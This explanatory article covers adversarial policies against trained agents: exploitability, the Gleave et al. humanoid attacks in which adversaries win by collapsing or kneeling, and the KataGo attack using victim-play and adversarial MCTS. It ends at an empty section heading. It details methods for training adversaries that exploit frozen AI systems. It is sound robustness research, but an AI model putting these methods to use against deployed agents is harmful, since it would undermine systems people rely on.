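# How trained adversaries defeat capable AI agents with behaviour that looks meaningless

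## What it means to exploit a trained agent

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that a program has learned solely to beat one particular trained opponent. In the simulated game You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot runs for a finish line and another tries to stop it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained a blocker that never stands up. It collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of the games, while an ordinary blocker wins 47%.

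An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes. Here, the policy is a trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent, the agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. If the reward depends only on winning, a blocker that beats a runner by lying down scores as well as one that wins by blocking.

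In a game, the reward also depends on the opponent. A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other side loses, as in chess, Go and the robot contests. The function u(π′, π) gives the average score that policy π′ earns against policy π. A best response to π is a policy π′ that maximizes this score. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a zero-sum game of this kind has a definite value, the average score that perfect play guarantees a player against any opponent.

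Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

e(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π), minus the value of the game.

The first term is what a best response earns against π, and the second is what the same player could earn against perfect play. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. When the two sides have different roles, researchers usually average exploitability over the roles.

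Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games. They left out partly cooperative situations such as driving because even the best possible policy may be exploitable there. A careful driver, for example, has no complete defence against someone who is willing to crash. In a zero-sum game, losing by more than the value of the game always points to a flaw in the loser's policy.

### A worked case: rock-paper-scissors

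In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. A victim is a trained agent whose policy stays fixed while somebody looks for a way to beat it. The victim in this example plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

| Opponent's fixed move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average score |
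|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 (against scissors) | 0.3 (against paper) | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 (against rock) | 0.3 (against scissors) | 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 (against paper) | 0.4 (against rock) | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response. Mixing moves cannot do better, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the three rows. The victim's exploitability is therefore 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, or about ten points over a hundred games.

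As a general strategy, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Yet the victim beats that scissors player by 0.1 per game. Paper beats the victim, the victim beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, a cycle known as non-transitivity. The equilibrium player can't be exploited, but it also gains nothing on average from the victim playing rock too often. To win the 0.1 per game, a player has to use a strategy that can itself be exploited.

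Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating, and the result of a match depends on the difference between the two agents' ratings. The agent that does best against one opponent therefore does best against all of them, so training against a single fixed opponent would produce a strong player. An adversarial policy depends on the cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues remarked that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

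Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set a practical test for exploitation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*: the adversary should beat the victim, the victim should beat some third player, and that third player should beat the adversary. Without the last condition, the adversary might just be a better player, such as a copy of the victim trained for longer. This circle is more surprising in the robot games than in rock-paper-scissors, because the human versions of those games appear transitive, with professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beating amateurs.

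Calculating an exact best response takes three rows for rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can do it for large games because it requires searching the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of decision points in Go at roughly 10^170. Researchers can instead train an adversary and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound, because the true best response does at least as well as the adversary. A search that finds no winning adversary therefore proves very little about whether one exists.

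Timbers and colleagues pointed out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They proposed also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. This seems right, and for Go it is close to unavoidable. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so every Go program has weak spots. The remaining questions are how hard they are to find and how badly the program fails once someone has found them.

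### Acting in the world instead of editing the input

Most earlier research on fooling neural networks dealt with adversarial examples. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier mislabels it. Later experiments fooled game-playing agents in the same way, by altering the images they received. In both cases, the attacker directly changes the victim's input.

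Outside the laboratory, an attacker rarely has that kind of access. Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but Gleave (2020) observed in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader's orders on an exchange will appear in a rival program's data feed, but the trader cannot change other traders' orders.

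An attacker using an adversarial policy controls one player in a shared world. That player can make only the moves open to any player, so the victim sees only situations that could really happen. In the robot games, the victim observes the positions of its opponent's joints, and the adversary can change those readings only by moving its own body. In Go, the adversary can place a stone or pass.

An attack on the Go program KataGo shows the limits of what counts as exploiting an agent. Lan and colleagues (2022) added two carefully chosen moves to a board position, which made KataGo play badly when it searched only a little before each move. Wang and colleagues objected that the altered record showed KataGo as having just made a poor move that it had not chosen. They added that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could win more simply, for example by making the opponent resign.

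### Why self-play was expected to prevent exploitation

The victims in these experiments learned through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and there were decent reasons to think it would also make them hard to exploit. The simplest is that a self-playing agent always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so the opponent should find any easy exploit, and further training should then remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, which would leave little room for strong players to form circles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

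Fictitious play is an idealised form of self-play, introduced in 1951, in which the player computes a best response each round to the average of all its earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average provably shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

Averaging matters here because training can cycle without it. If each new policy is a best response to only the previous one, always-rock leads to always-paper, then always-scissors, then always-rock again. Each policy beats the one before it, but the sequence returns to where it started. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence converges, the result is an equilibrium, but convergence isn't guaranteed. Smaller steps don't solve the problem. In the experiments of *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), simple self-play on rock-paper-scissors circled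 around the equilibrium, which plays each move one-third of the time, without reaching it.

Practical training departs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem assumes exact best responses, while reinforcement learning finds approximate ones. It also describes the average of all the policies over unlimited rounds, whereas developers usually stop after a fixed amount of training and deploy the last network. Even in a transitive game, learning can stall in a local minimum or be limited by what the network can represent, according to *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on self-play for robot-like control tasks.

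Gleave and colleagues argue that because copies of one agent resemble each other, training may end in a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either side but a very different policy would win easily. An adversary that starts from random behaviour will probably begin far from that equilibrium.

Murphy writes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in games such as Go, where both players see the full state of the game, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* says that repeated best responses may not converge even in these games. Even if the ideal procedure is guaranteed to converge, that guarantee does not extend to a network that has been trained on only a tiny fraction of Go positions.

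Ordinary self-play can still produce agents that are hard to exploit in some games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability for five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks. Across 7,000 training runs, algorithms built on game theory did not outperform standard reinforcement learning in self-play. Tuning appears to matter most, particularly a much larger bonus for keeping choices random than is normal in single-agent training. But these games are small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, and low exploitability in them is weak evidence about a game the size of Go.

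Trained agents were even easier to exploit in a more complex game, the fighting game Street Fighter. In the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) took the best agents from five multi-agent training methods, froze each one and trained a new opponent against it. Street Fighter is symmetric, so an unexploitable policy would hold any opponent to about half the wins. The new opponents won 88% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the training method and which side of the screen the frozen agent stood on.

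A large gain in ordinary strength brought almost no protection against the fresh opponents. League training, in which a population of agents includes some trained only to beat the main ones, produced a left-side agent rated 1682 on the Elo scale, while plain simultaneous learning produced one rated 1082. By the Elo formula, a 600-point gap means that the stronger agent should win about 97% of their games. Yet the fresh opponents beat the stronger agent 94% of the time and the weaker one 96%. These were not expert players, and the game's built-in computer opponent could still defeat most of them.

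### What "looks meaningless" means

Behaviour looks meaningless, as the term is used here, when a person who understands the task can see no purpose in it. People expect a blocker to stand up, watch the runner and get in the way. A robot twitching on the floor does none of this, and Gleave and colleagues described what their adversaries do as "seemingly random and uncoordinated behavior". The behaviour's purpose is to exploit a particular victim, so an observer who knows only the rules of the game cannot see it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper looks mindless to an observer who doesn't know that the other player often chooses rock.

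Some exploits look like ordinary play. Ding reports that people could beat the Street Fighter agents fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and adding well-timed low kicks, which a spectator would see as just cautious play.

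## How an adversary is trained against a fixed opponent

A person can look for weaknesses in a trained agent by playing against it repeatedly. A learning algorithm can do the same over millions of games, and finding them is much easier if the opponent never changes.

### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game. At each step the game is in a state s, which for the robots covers the position and speed of every joint. The adversary, the agent in training, picks an action a_α, and the victim picks an action a_ν. A transition function T(s, a_α, a_ν) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. Each player then receives a reward, which may depend on s, both actions and s′.

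Learning in such a game is hard when both players learn at once, because a move that worked yesterday may fail today. Fixing the victim's policy π_ν removes this difficulty. The victim becomes part of the adversary's surroundings, like the floor or gravity, and the adversary faces a new transition function:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s).

Here π_ν(· | s) stands for the probabilities that the victim's policy gives to its possible actions in state s. The reward changes in the same way:

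R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′).

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) writes out the random draw as a sum over the victim's possible actions. Each term is the chance that the victim takes that action multiplied by the chance that the two players' actions together lead to s′.

Suppose a blocker lies still while a runner approaches. The runner takes a short step 70% of the time and leaps 30% of the time, and it falls after 10% of its short steps and 60% of its leaps. If the blocker lies still, the runner falls with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. The blocker doesn't need to know the runner's probabilities, because it learns over many attempts that the runner falls about a quarter of the time when it lies still.

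What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem in reinforcement learning. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t · R′_α(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), added up over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, ...

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It was 0.99 in the robot experiments, so a win 100 steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate win (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Apart from this preference for quick wins, the policy that solves the problem is the best response to the victim.

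The attacker can't calculate that policy from the rules of the game alone. The rules of Go determine T exactly, but T_α also depends on how the victim acts, which the attacker can learn only by watching it. Some of the robot victims also have networks with a memory of earlier moments, so strictly speaking the state must include that memory, which the adversary cannot see.

The assumption that a victim never changes is realistic for some deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, add that a maker of drones or legged robots may leave months or years between updates, during which one exploit would work against every customer's machine. The assumption is less realistic when a developer retrains the model often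 or an operator can step in after a few strange defeats.

### What the attacker can see

The experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The victim's actions, in as many games as the attacker likes | The robot games |
| Gray-box | Also the output of the victim's network for any input | Go |
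| White-box | Also the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Neither of the main attacks |

With gray-box access, an attacker can run the network on any board position, including one that has never come up in a game, and see how likely it is to choose each move. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues chose not to use them, so their result also applies to programs whose weights are secret.

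An attacker with white-box access to the victim's weights could also succeed trivially by copying the victim. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the copy would win half its games against the original without any training.

### The recipe for the robots

Gleave and colleagues started each adversary from random weights and trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the adversary plays with its current policy, and PPO estimates an advantage for each action, meaning how much better things went than the adversary predicted. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

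The algorithm limits how far the policy can move in one round. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in that round brings no gain. This keeps one lucky game from wrecking a policy that mostly works.

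Each round of training used 16,384 time steps of play from eight parallel simulations, and the algorithm went through that data four times. Training lasted 20 million steps, or about 1,200 rounds, and took around eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, the researchers trained five adversaries from different random starts and kept the best.

The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew. The victims had learned from a similar reward, but early in their training they also received a second one during play to guide them.

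### The recipe for Go

A new adversary making random moves will almost never beat a strong Go program, so a reward given only at the end of the game teaches it very little. The victim also looks ahead before it moves. Wang and colleagues therefore based their adversary's training on KataGo's method, which follows that of the earlier program AlphaZero.

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree. Whenever the searching player is to move, it picks the move c with the highest

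V(c) + k · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after c, and P(c) is the policy head's probability for c. S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions examined from the current position x onwards and from c onwards, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but that the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search instead favours moves that are bad for the searching player. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search adds it to the tree. The number of positions examined before each real move is called the number of visits.

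KataGo normally trains by playing itself. Its policy head learns to predict which moves its search will favour, and its value head learns to predict who will win. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the two players with a frozen victim and called the procedure victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because learning from the victim's turns would partly teach it to imitate the victim.

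The search also had to change, because ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent will find good replies and so gives little value to a trap that works only if the opponent blunders. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) keeps the usual rule for the adversary's turns but predicts what the victim would play on the victim's turns. If the victim's network would make a particular blunder 60% of the time, the blunder appears in about 60% of the simulations that reach that position, and the adversary can plan to exploit it. The approximate best response method of Timbers and colleagues uses the same idea.

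There are three main versions of A-MCTS:

| Version | How it predicts the victim's reply | Cost and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Draws a move from the victim's policy head | Cheap, and exact for a victim that doesn't search, but underrates one that does |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy head over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Up to eight times the cost of simulating the victim |
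| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs a separate search for the victim at each of its turns | The most accurate, but multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits |

The adversary normally used 600 visits per move. A-MCTS-R would need roughly 600 × 4,096, or about 2.5 million, evaluations per move to fully simulate a victim that uses 4,096 visits. The researchers therefore trained with A-MCTS-S, which needs less computation. A-MCTS-S++ did no better in their tests.

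Even a rough simulation of the victim's search can help. Wang and colleagues took five positions where the adversary had blundered away a won game against a victim searching with a million visits. They reran the adversary's choice of move with A-MCTS-R, varying how much victim search it simulated. Ten simulated visits were enough to find the right move in two of the positions, while the others needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000. Five positions is a small sample, but the results suggest that some of the adversary's losses came from a poor model of the victim, and that an attacker with more funding could do better.

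### Starting with easier opponents

The adversary had no hope of winning its first games against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. They drew these from KataGo's published checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved throughout its training. The curriculum for the main attack had 28 stages. The adversary first played a small, early checkpoint that did no search, and moved on to a later one when it won more than half its games. The eleventh checkpoint was the strongest network. After that stage, the researchers strengthened the victim by doubling its visits at each stage, from 2 up to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to move on.

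The adversary also learned from games it lost. KataGo's network has extra outputs that predict, for example, which player will own each point of the board, and these can be trained on any finished game.

A chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues suggests why such help matters. They trained an attacker from random weights against several versions of an AlphaZero-style program. The attacker learned to exploit a version that had trained for 50,000 steps, but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. They believe it never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggested starting from a network that had already learned to predict the results of self-play.

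The curriculum also shaped the exploit. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied games from different points in training and found no consistent strategy in the early wins. Later, the adversary lured the victim into building a large group of stones that was about to run out of liberties, the empty neighbouring points that a group needs to survive. Later still, it turned mainly to cyclic groups, which close into a ring around other stones. As it improved against the strong networks, its win rate against the first, weakest checkpoint fell, which would not have happened if it were simply getting better at Go.

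### Why the winners look odd

The reward is the clearest reason for the strange behaviour. Neither recipe rewards good style or the ability to beat anyone else. A fixed victim also cannot learn from its defeats, so the adversary never needs a second plan. Both points follow from how the training works. In the robot sumo game, where a wrestler loses as soon as it falls over, the adversary learned to kneel instead of lying down. This suggests that the odd behaviour goes as far as the rules allow, though sumo differs from the other robot games in other ways too.

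Another likely reason is that the victim is best at handling strong, ordinary play, because self-play has already trained it against competent opponents. An adversary that improves in the normal way has to beat the victim at that kind of play, while one that reaches unusual positions may meet much less resistance. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because neither team trained a second adversary that had to play well and compared how much training each needed. Go provides some indirect support. More search normally makes a Go program stronger, but giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it and may have hurt, which suggests that its success did not depend on reading the game more deeply.

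Starting the adversary from random weights may matter too. Wang and colleagues did this partly because their rules forbade copying the victim, and partly to encourage exploration. They feared that an adversary starting from a good player's weights would just become a stronger Go player.

Later experiments give this idea mixed support, showing that the starting weights can affect which exploit training finds but don't determine it. Tseng and colleagues attacked the same KataGo network from two starting points. An adversary that began from an early, non-cyclic stage of the original training run found a new exploit, in which the victim needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that began from a finished cyclic attacker found another cyclic attack. But against a different victim, adversaries with an early and a late starting point both found cyclic attacks.

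An adversary can also learn odd behaviour when it starts from a trained network instead of random weights. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint, which had learned Go in the normal way. Its victim had a hand-written defence that prevented it from passing in most situations. The adversary learned to set up seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The victim should have passed, but the defence prevented this, so it made the losing move. The adversary lost to the same network without the defence, so its success depended on that one weakness.

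### Later variants

Bui and colleagues tried to make better use of what the adversary sees. An adversary that learns only from past games may not know how the victim will act in situations it hasn't reached yet. Their method therefore trains an imitator of the victim alongside the adversary, and the adversary uses the imitator's predictions. A third network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the real victim. The imitator's score at each step is log D minus the adversary's reward, so it scores well by acting like the victim while keeping the adversary's reward low, which makes it a slightly tougher opponent than the real victim.

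The method needs only black-box access. In the four robot games, Bui and colleagues report more wins and draws for their adversaries than for earlier ones. They count draws along with wins, so their results are not directly comparable with Gleave and colleagues' win rates.

Ma and colleagues studied attackers who control a team and see only part of the field. They proved that the task still reduces to a one-sided problem when the opposing team's policy is fixed. Their method, SUB-PLAY, divides the task by how many opponents are visible. Against two opponents there are three cases (none, one or two visible), and each attacking agent learns a separate policy for each case. Some cases are rare, so the method shares experience between similar ones. During an attack, a simple hand-written rule switches to the policy for the current case. SUB-PLAY outperformed the ordinary method in two simulated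 team games, including a predator-prey game.

Two attacks from 2025 change which agent the attacker controls and how it rewards that agent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a neutral agent in a multi-agent system, so the adversary need not be the victim's direct opponent. The paper also argues against using the negative of the victim's reward as the only training signal, because against a cooperating team nearly all the early feedback is then bad and the adversary struggles to learn. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for applying the same hand-designed goals to every task. Its method uses language models to design a reward for each victim and looks for the critical states in which interference does the most damage.

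These richer rewards could make attacks easier to train, but they also make odd behaviour harder to explain. If an adversary is rewarded only for winning, any strange habit must have come from the search for wins, but if a language model wrote part of the reward, the habit may have come from that part instead.

### Can't any fixed policy be beaten?

One could object that the adversary's success is unsurprising, because a player that practises for millions of games against an opponent that never changes should eventually win.

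Not every fixed policy can be beaten. The equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors follows a fixed policy, and no amount of practice will beat it on average. But any policy that falls short of equilibrium can be beaten, and that includes every practical Go program. Gleave and colleagues grant that a successful attack may seem unsurprising at first. They reply that the failures had stayed hidden in agents that looked strong and that self-play was supposed to make robust.

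An adversary's win is better judged by how much training it took and how good the adversary is at the task. Tseng and colleagues offer a benchmark for the amount of training. Repeating the victim's whole training would produce an equal player, which wins half the time, so beating a victim half the time should never take more training than the victim had. An attack becomes interesting when it takes far less. The robot adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims, and training the main KataGo adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

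These figures slightly understate the training an attack requires. Gleave and colleagues first tried 100 random combinations of training settings, and the 3% figure doesn't include that search. The KataGo figure omits the compute used to produce the checkpoints in the curriculum. However, those checkpoints were free to download, and an attacker can reuse good settings against many victims.

The KataGo adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo cannot come from playing better Go. Its low training compute alone would not prove that it had found a flaw, since a more efficient training method might produce a better player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute.

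## Humanoid robots that win by falling down

Research on adversarial policies began with simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues released their experiment in 2019 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They attacked robots that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained against each other at OpenAI for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). The OpenAI team had published the trained networks. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gleave said that using OpenAI's agents was fairer because nobody could then attribute the results to mistakes in how the attackers had trained the victims.

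### The games and their players

The games take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most of the players are humanoids with 17 motorised joints. The others are "ants", four-legged robots with eight motorised joints.

| Game | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner wins by reaching the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker wins by getting the ball between the goalposts; otherwise the goalie wins, if it has stayed near the goal | 3 kickers |
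| Sumo Humans | A wrestler wins by staying up after the other has fallen | 3 humanoids |
| Sumo Ants | As in Sumo Humans | 4 ants |

Each victim had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues also gave the victims an extra reward for basics such as standing up and moving towards the goal, which they phased out over the first 10–15% of training.

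The robots learned some impressive skills. Blockers raised their arms to bar the way, runners ducked, and one kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalie. The wrestlers also coped when the researchers put one alone in the ring and pushed it with simulated wind, a situation they had never trained for. In the weakest wind it lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a robot trained only to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind the averages were closer, at 123 and 95 steps.

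OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a blog post about the same project, had already reported that agents trained together became finely tuned to each other and failed against new opponents. To address this, the team varied the opponents, using earlier versions and other agents trained in parallel.

The original scoring also gave opponents a reason to stay standing. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing otherwise. A goalie that prevented a goal earned a bonus of 500 points for standing and another 500 for touching the ball. Bansal and colleagues found that these goalie bonuses made the defending look more realistic. The adversaries' reward included no bonuses for standing or touching the ball.

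The victims had therefore probably met few skilled opponents that stayed on the floor when they could have stood. They must have met many clumsy ones, though, because an untrained humanoid can't stand. The runner also had a strong incentive to get past a fallen blocker, because it lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to reach the line, whether or not the blocker was standing.

### What the adversaries did

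The adversaries trained for far less time than their victims. Gleave told Filan that he had expected the attempt to fail because the adversaries had no easier opponents to practise on, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

In Kick and Defend, the adversary is the goalie. It drops to the ground and wriggles with its limbs contorted. It never touches the kicker or tries to block the ball, yet the kicker usually fails to score. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes one game in which the kicker danced sideways, stamped its feet, waved an arm and fell over.

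Against one of the three kickers, an ordinary goalie won 80% of games and the adversary won 93%, according to slides by Gleave and colleagues. This cut the kicker's share of wins from about 20% to 7%. The adversary's advantage over an ordinary player was larger in You Shall Not Pass, where lying down nearly doubled the blocker's win rate.

In Sumo Humans, where a fall loses the match, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of its games against the first victim, which kept falling over as it tried to tackle the kneeling robot. Against the other two victims it won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary wrestlers did, one of which beat the second victim 71% of the time. Kneeling seems to exploit the first victim's way of attacking more than any weakness that all three share.

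The rules partly explain why an adversary can win by doing so little. Gleave pointed out to Filan that a goalie wins by default if the kicker never kicks the ball, so the adversary only has to make the kicker malfunction. The blocker has the same advantage over the runner. An adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalie and then get up and score. The team tried both roles in early experiments and concentrated on the goalie because it worked better. Gleave suspected that an adversarial kicker also exists but would be much harder to train.

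Other researchers have reproduced the attack, mostly with lower win rates. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which independently reran all four games, found the same falling and kneeling. In its version of Kick and Defend, the kicker tended to stay standing but run out of time without kicking the ball.

| Game | Adversary's win rate, Gleave and colleagues | Adversary's win rate, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* |
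|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 71% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% (one kicker) | 81% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 1 | 88% | 70% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 2 | 62% | 12% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 3 | 45% | 36% |
| Sumo Ants | 12% at most | No success against any victim |

Bui and colleagues compared several attacks in the same games, and the best won 68% of the time in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results. The basic result looks reliable in the two games with a default winner, but the sumo figures vary so much between experiments that no single one deserves much weight.

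In 2025, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* still used humanoid sumo as a test. Its method designed a reward for the game, much of which concerns posture. Until the adversary wins a game, standing tall, upright and steady carries 70% of the weight in its step-by-step reward. That share shrinks towards zero as its win rate rises, and terms for fighting replace it. The 2019 adversary had no such guidance and found its stable kneeling position from wins and losses alone.

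### Gleave's account of the failures as bugs

In the interview with Filan, Gleave said the adversary does something very specific that "triggers a glitch or a bug in the victim policy". A program can work well for years and still fail on one unusual input, and you couldn't detect the fault from its normal performance. Similarly, these victims beat ordinary opponents in many games and mostly coped with opponents that moved at random. They also did much better against the adversary when they could not see it.

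Gleave's best guess is that a victim learns in self-play to respond to any feature of its opponent that helps it win, including features that are reliable only in normal play. The direction a goalie faces, for example, may predict which way it will dive, so the kicker learns to step the other way. A goalie lying on the floor with its limbs at extreme angles could push that signal far beyond its usual range, making the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance. Gleave stressed that this was a guess and that nobody yet understood the failures well.

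A further experiment suggests that self-play missed the bugs because it had settled into a local equilibrium. The team took ordinary opponents, which already beat the victims in many games, and continued training them with the attack method, but these opponents did not improve. Adversaries that started from random weights, with no skill, did find the exploits.

Filan suggested that an agent and its copy may also share a blind spot. Gleave agreed, and added that neither player has any incentive to fix a blind spot that the other never exploits. He also suspected that in many steps of self-play the agent learns to exploit silly bugs in its current opponent, so only some of what it learns makes it better in general.

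### Humanoids and ants

Image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues expected something similar for robots, and included Sumo Ants to test this. The adversary controls only the numbers in the victim's observations that describe the adversary's own joint positions, of which there are 24 in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants.

If each number could take only ten values, the humanoid would have 10^24 possible combinations, a billion times as many as the ant's 10^15. Many combinations are physically impossible, since limbs can't pass through each other and joints bend only so far. Still, training can cover only a tiny part of the humanoid's combinations, which leaves more postures that the victim may handle badly.

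The results fit this idea. The adversary won between 45% and 88% of its games against the humanoid wrestlers, but no more than 12% against any of the four ants.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the two bodies also differ in shape and stability. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass. Gleave told Filan that it stays up even if it applies a roughly constant force at every joint, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. A bad response to the adversary is therefore likely to make a humanoid fall, which loses the match, while an ant that responds just as badly may stay standing.

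Later work by Bui and colleagues gives some support to this alternative. In Sumo Ants, their adversary had the highest combined rate of wins and draws among the attacks they compared, but it won fewer games than the baseline adversary. Training had in effect taught it to play for draws, so it may be possible to stop an ant from winning without being able to knock it over.

During the interview, Filan proposed testing the two explanations by matching an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim. The humanoid would observe only 15 numbers from the ant but would still have to balance. If the attack failed, that would suggest that how many numbers the adversary controls matters. If it succeeded, that would point towards the humanoid's instability, though the ant might just be winning by shoving. OpenAI had not trained any agents for this match, so Gleave's team would have had to train its own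 victims.

The attack is probably harder when the adversary controls very little of what the victim sees. Some simple simulations represent each player as a moving point, so the victim sees only two coordinates for its opponent. Gleave thought the attack would be hard to carry out in such simulations, and chose robots partly for this reason.

### The skill of the victims

None of these robots was close to human ability. Gleave called them "pretty good kickers, but they're not about to win the World Cup". A sceptic could argue that the attack exploited gaps in half-trained agents that better training would close. Wang and colleagues point to a related problem with the robot games, where an adversary can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A humanoid that misplaces a foot slightly may fall, which can decide the game.

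The victims had some skill. The runner got past an ordinary trained blocker in about half of its games, the wrestlers had held up fairly well in the wind, and all of them were among the best agents of their kind at the time. But this shows only that they were competent by the standards of the late 2010s, which the sceptic can accept. Gleave and colleagues also acknowledge in their slides that they had tested only one family of games and only victims trained by self-play.

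In 2020 Gleave was unsure whether the attack would work on an agent that could beat top human players. He expected a neural network playing alone would still be vulnerable. He thought a program that also searches ahead, as the Go program AlphaGo does, would be much harder to exploit, because the adversary would have to fool it even after it had examined the consequences of a stupid move.

Wang and colleagues, a team that again included Gleave, attacked the Go program KataGo to test whether low skill explains these failures. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually difficult to exploit, since it plays far above human level and searches ahead. Go moves are also discrete, so an adversary can't cause a slight stumble and has to make the victim choose a bad move. Their adversary still won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Low skill therefore can't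 be the general explanation, although a result in Go does not settle whether a much better humanoid would still fall over in front of a wriggling goalie.

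## How an exploit differs from random or unfamiliar behaviour

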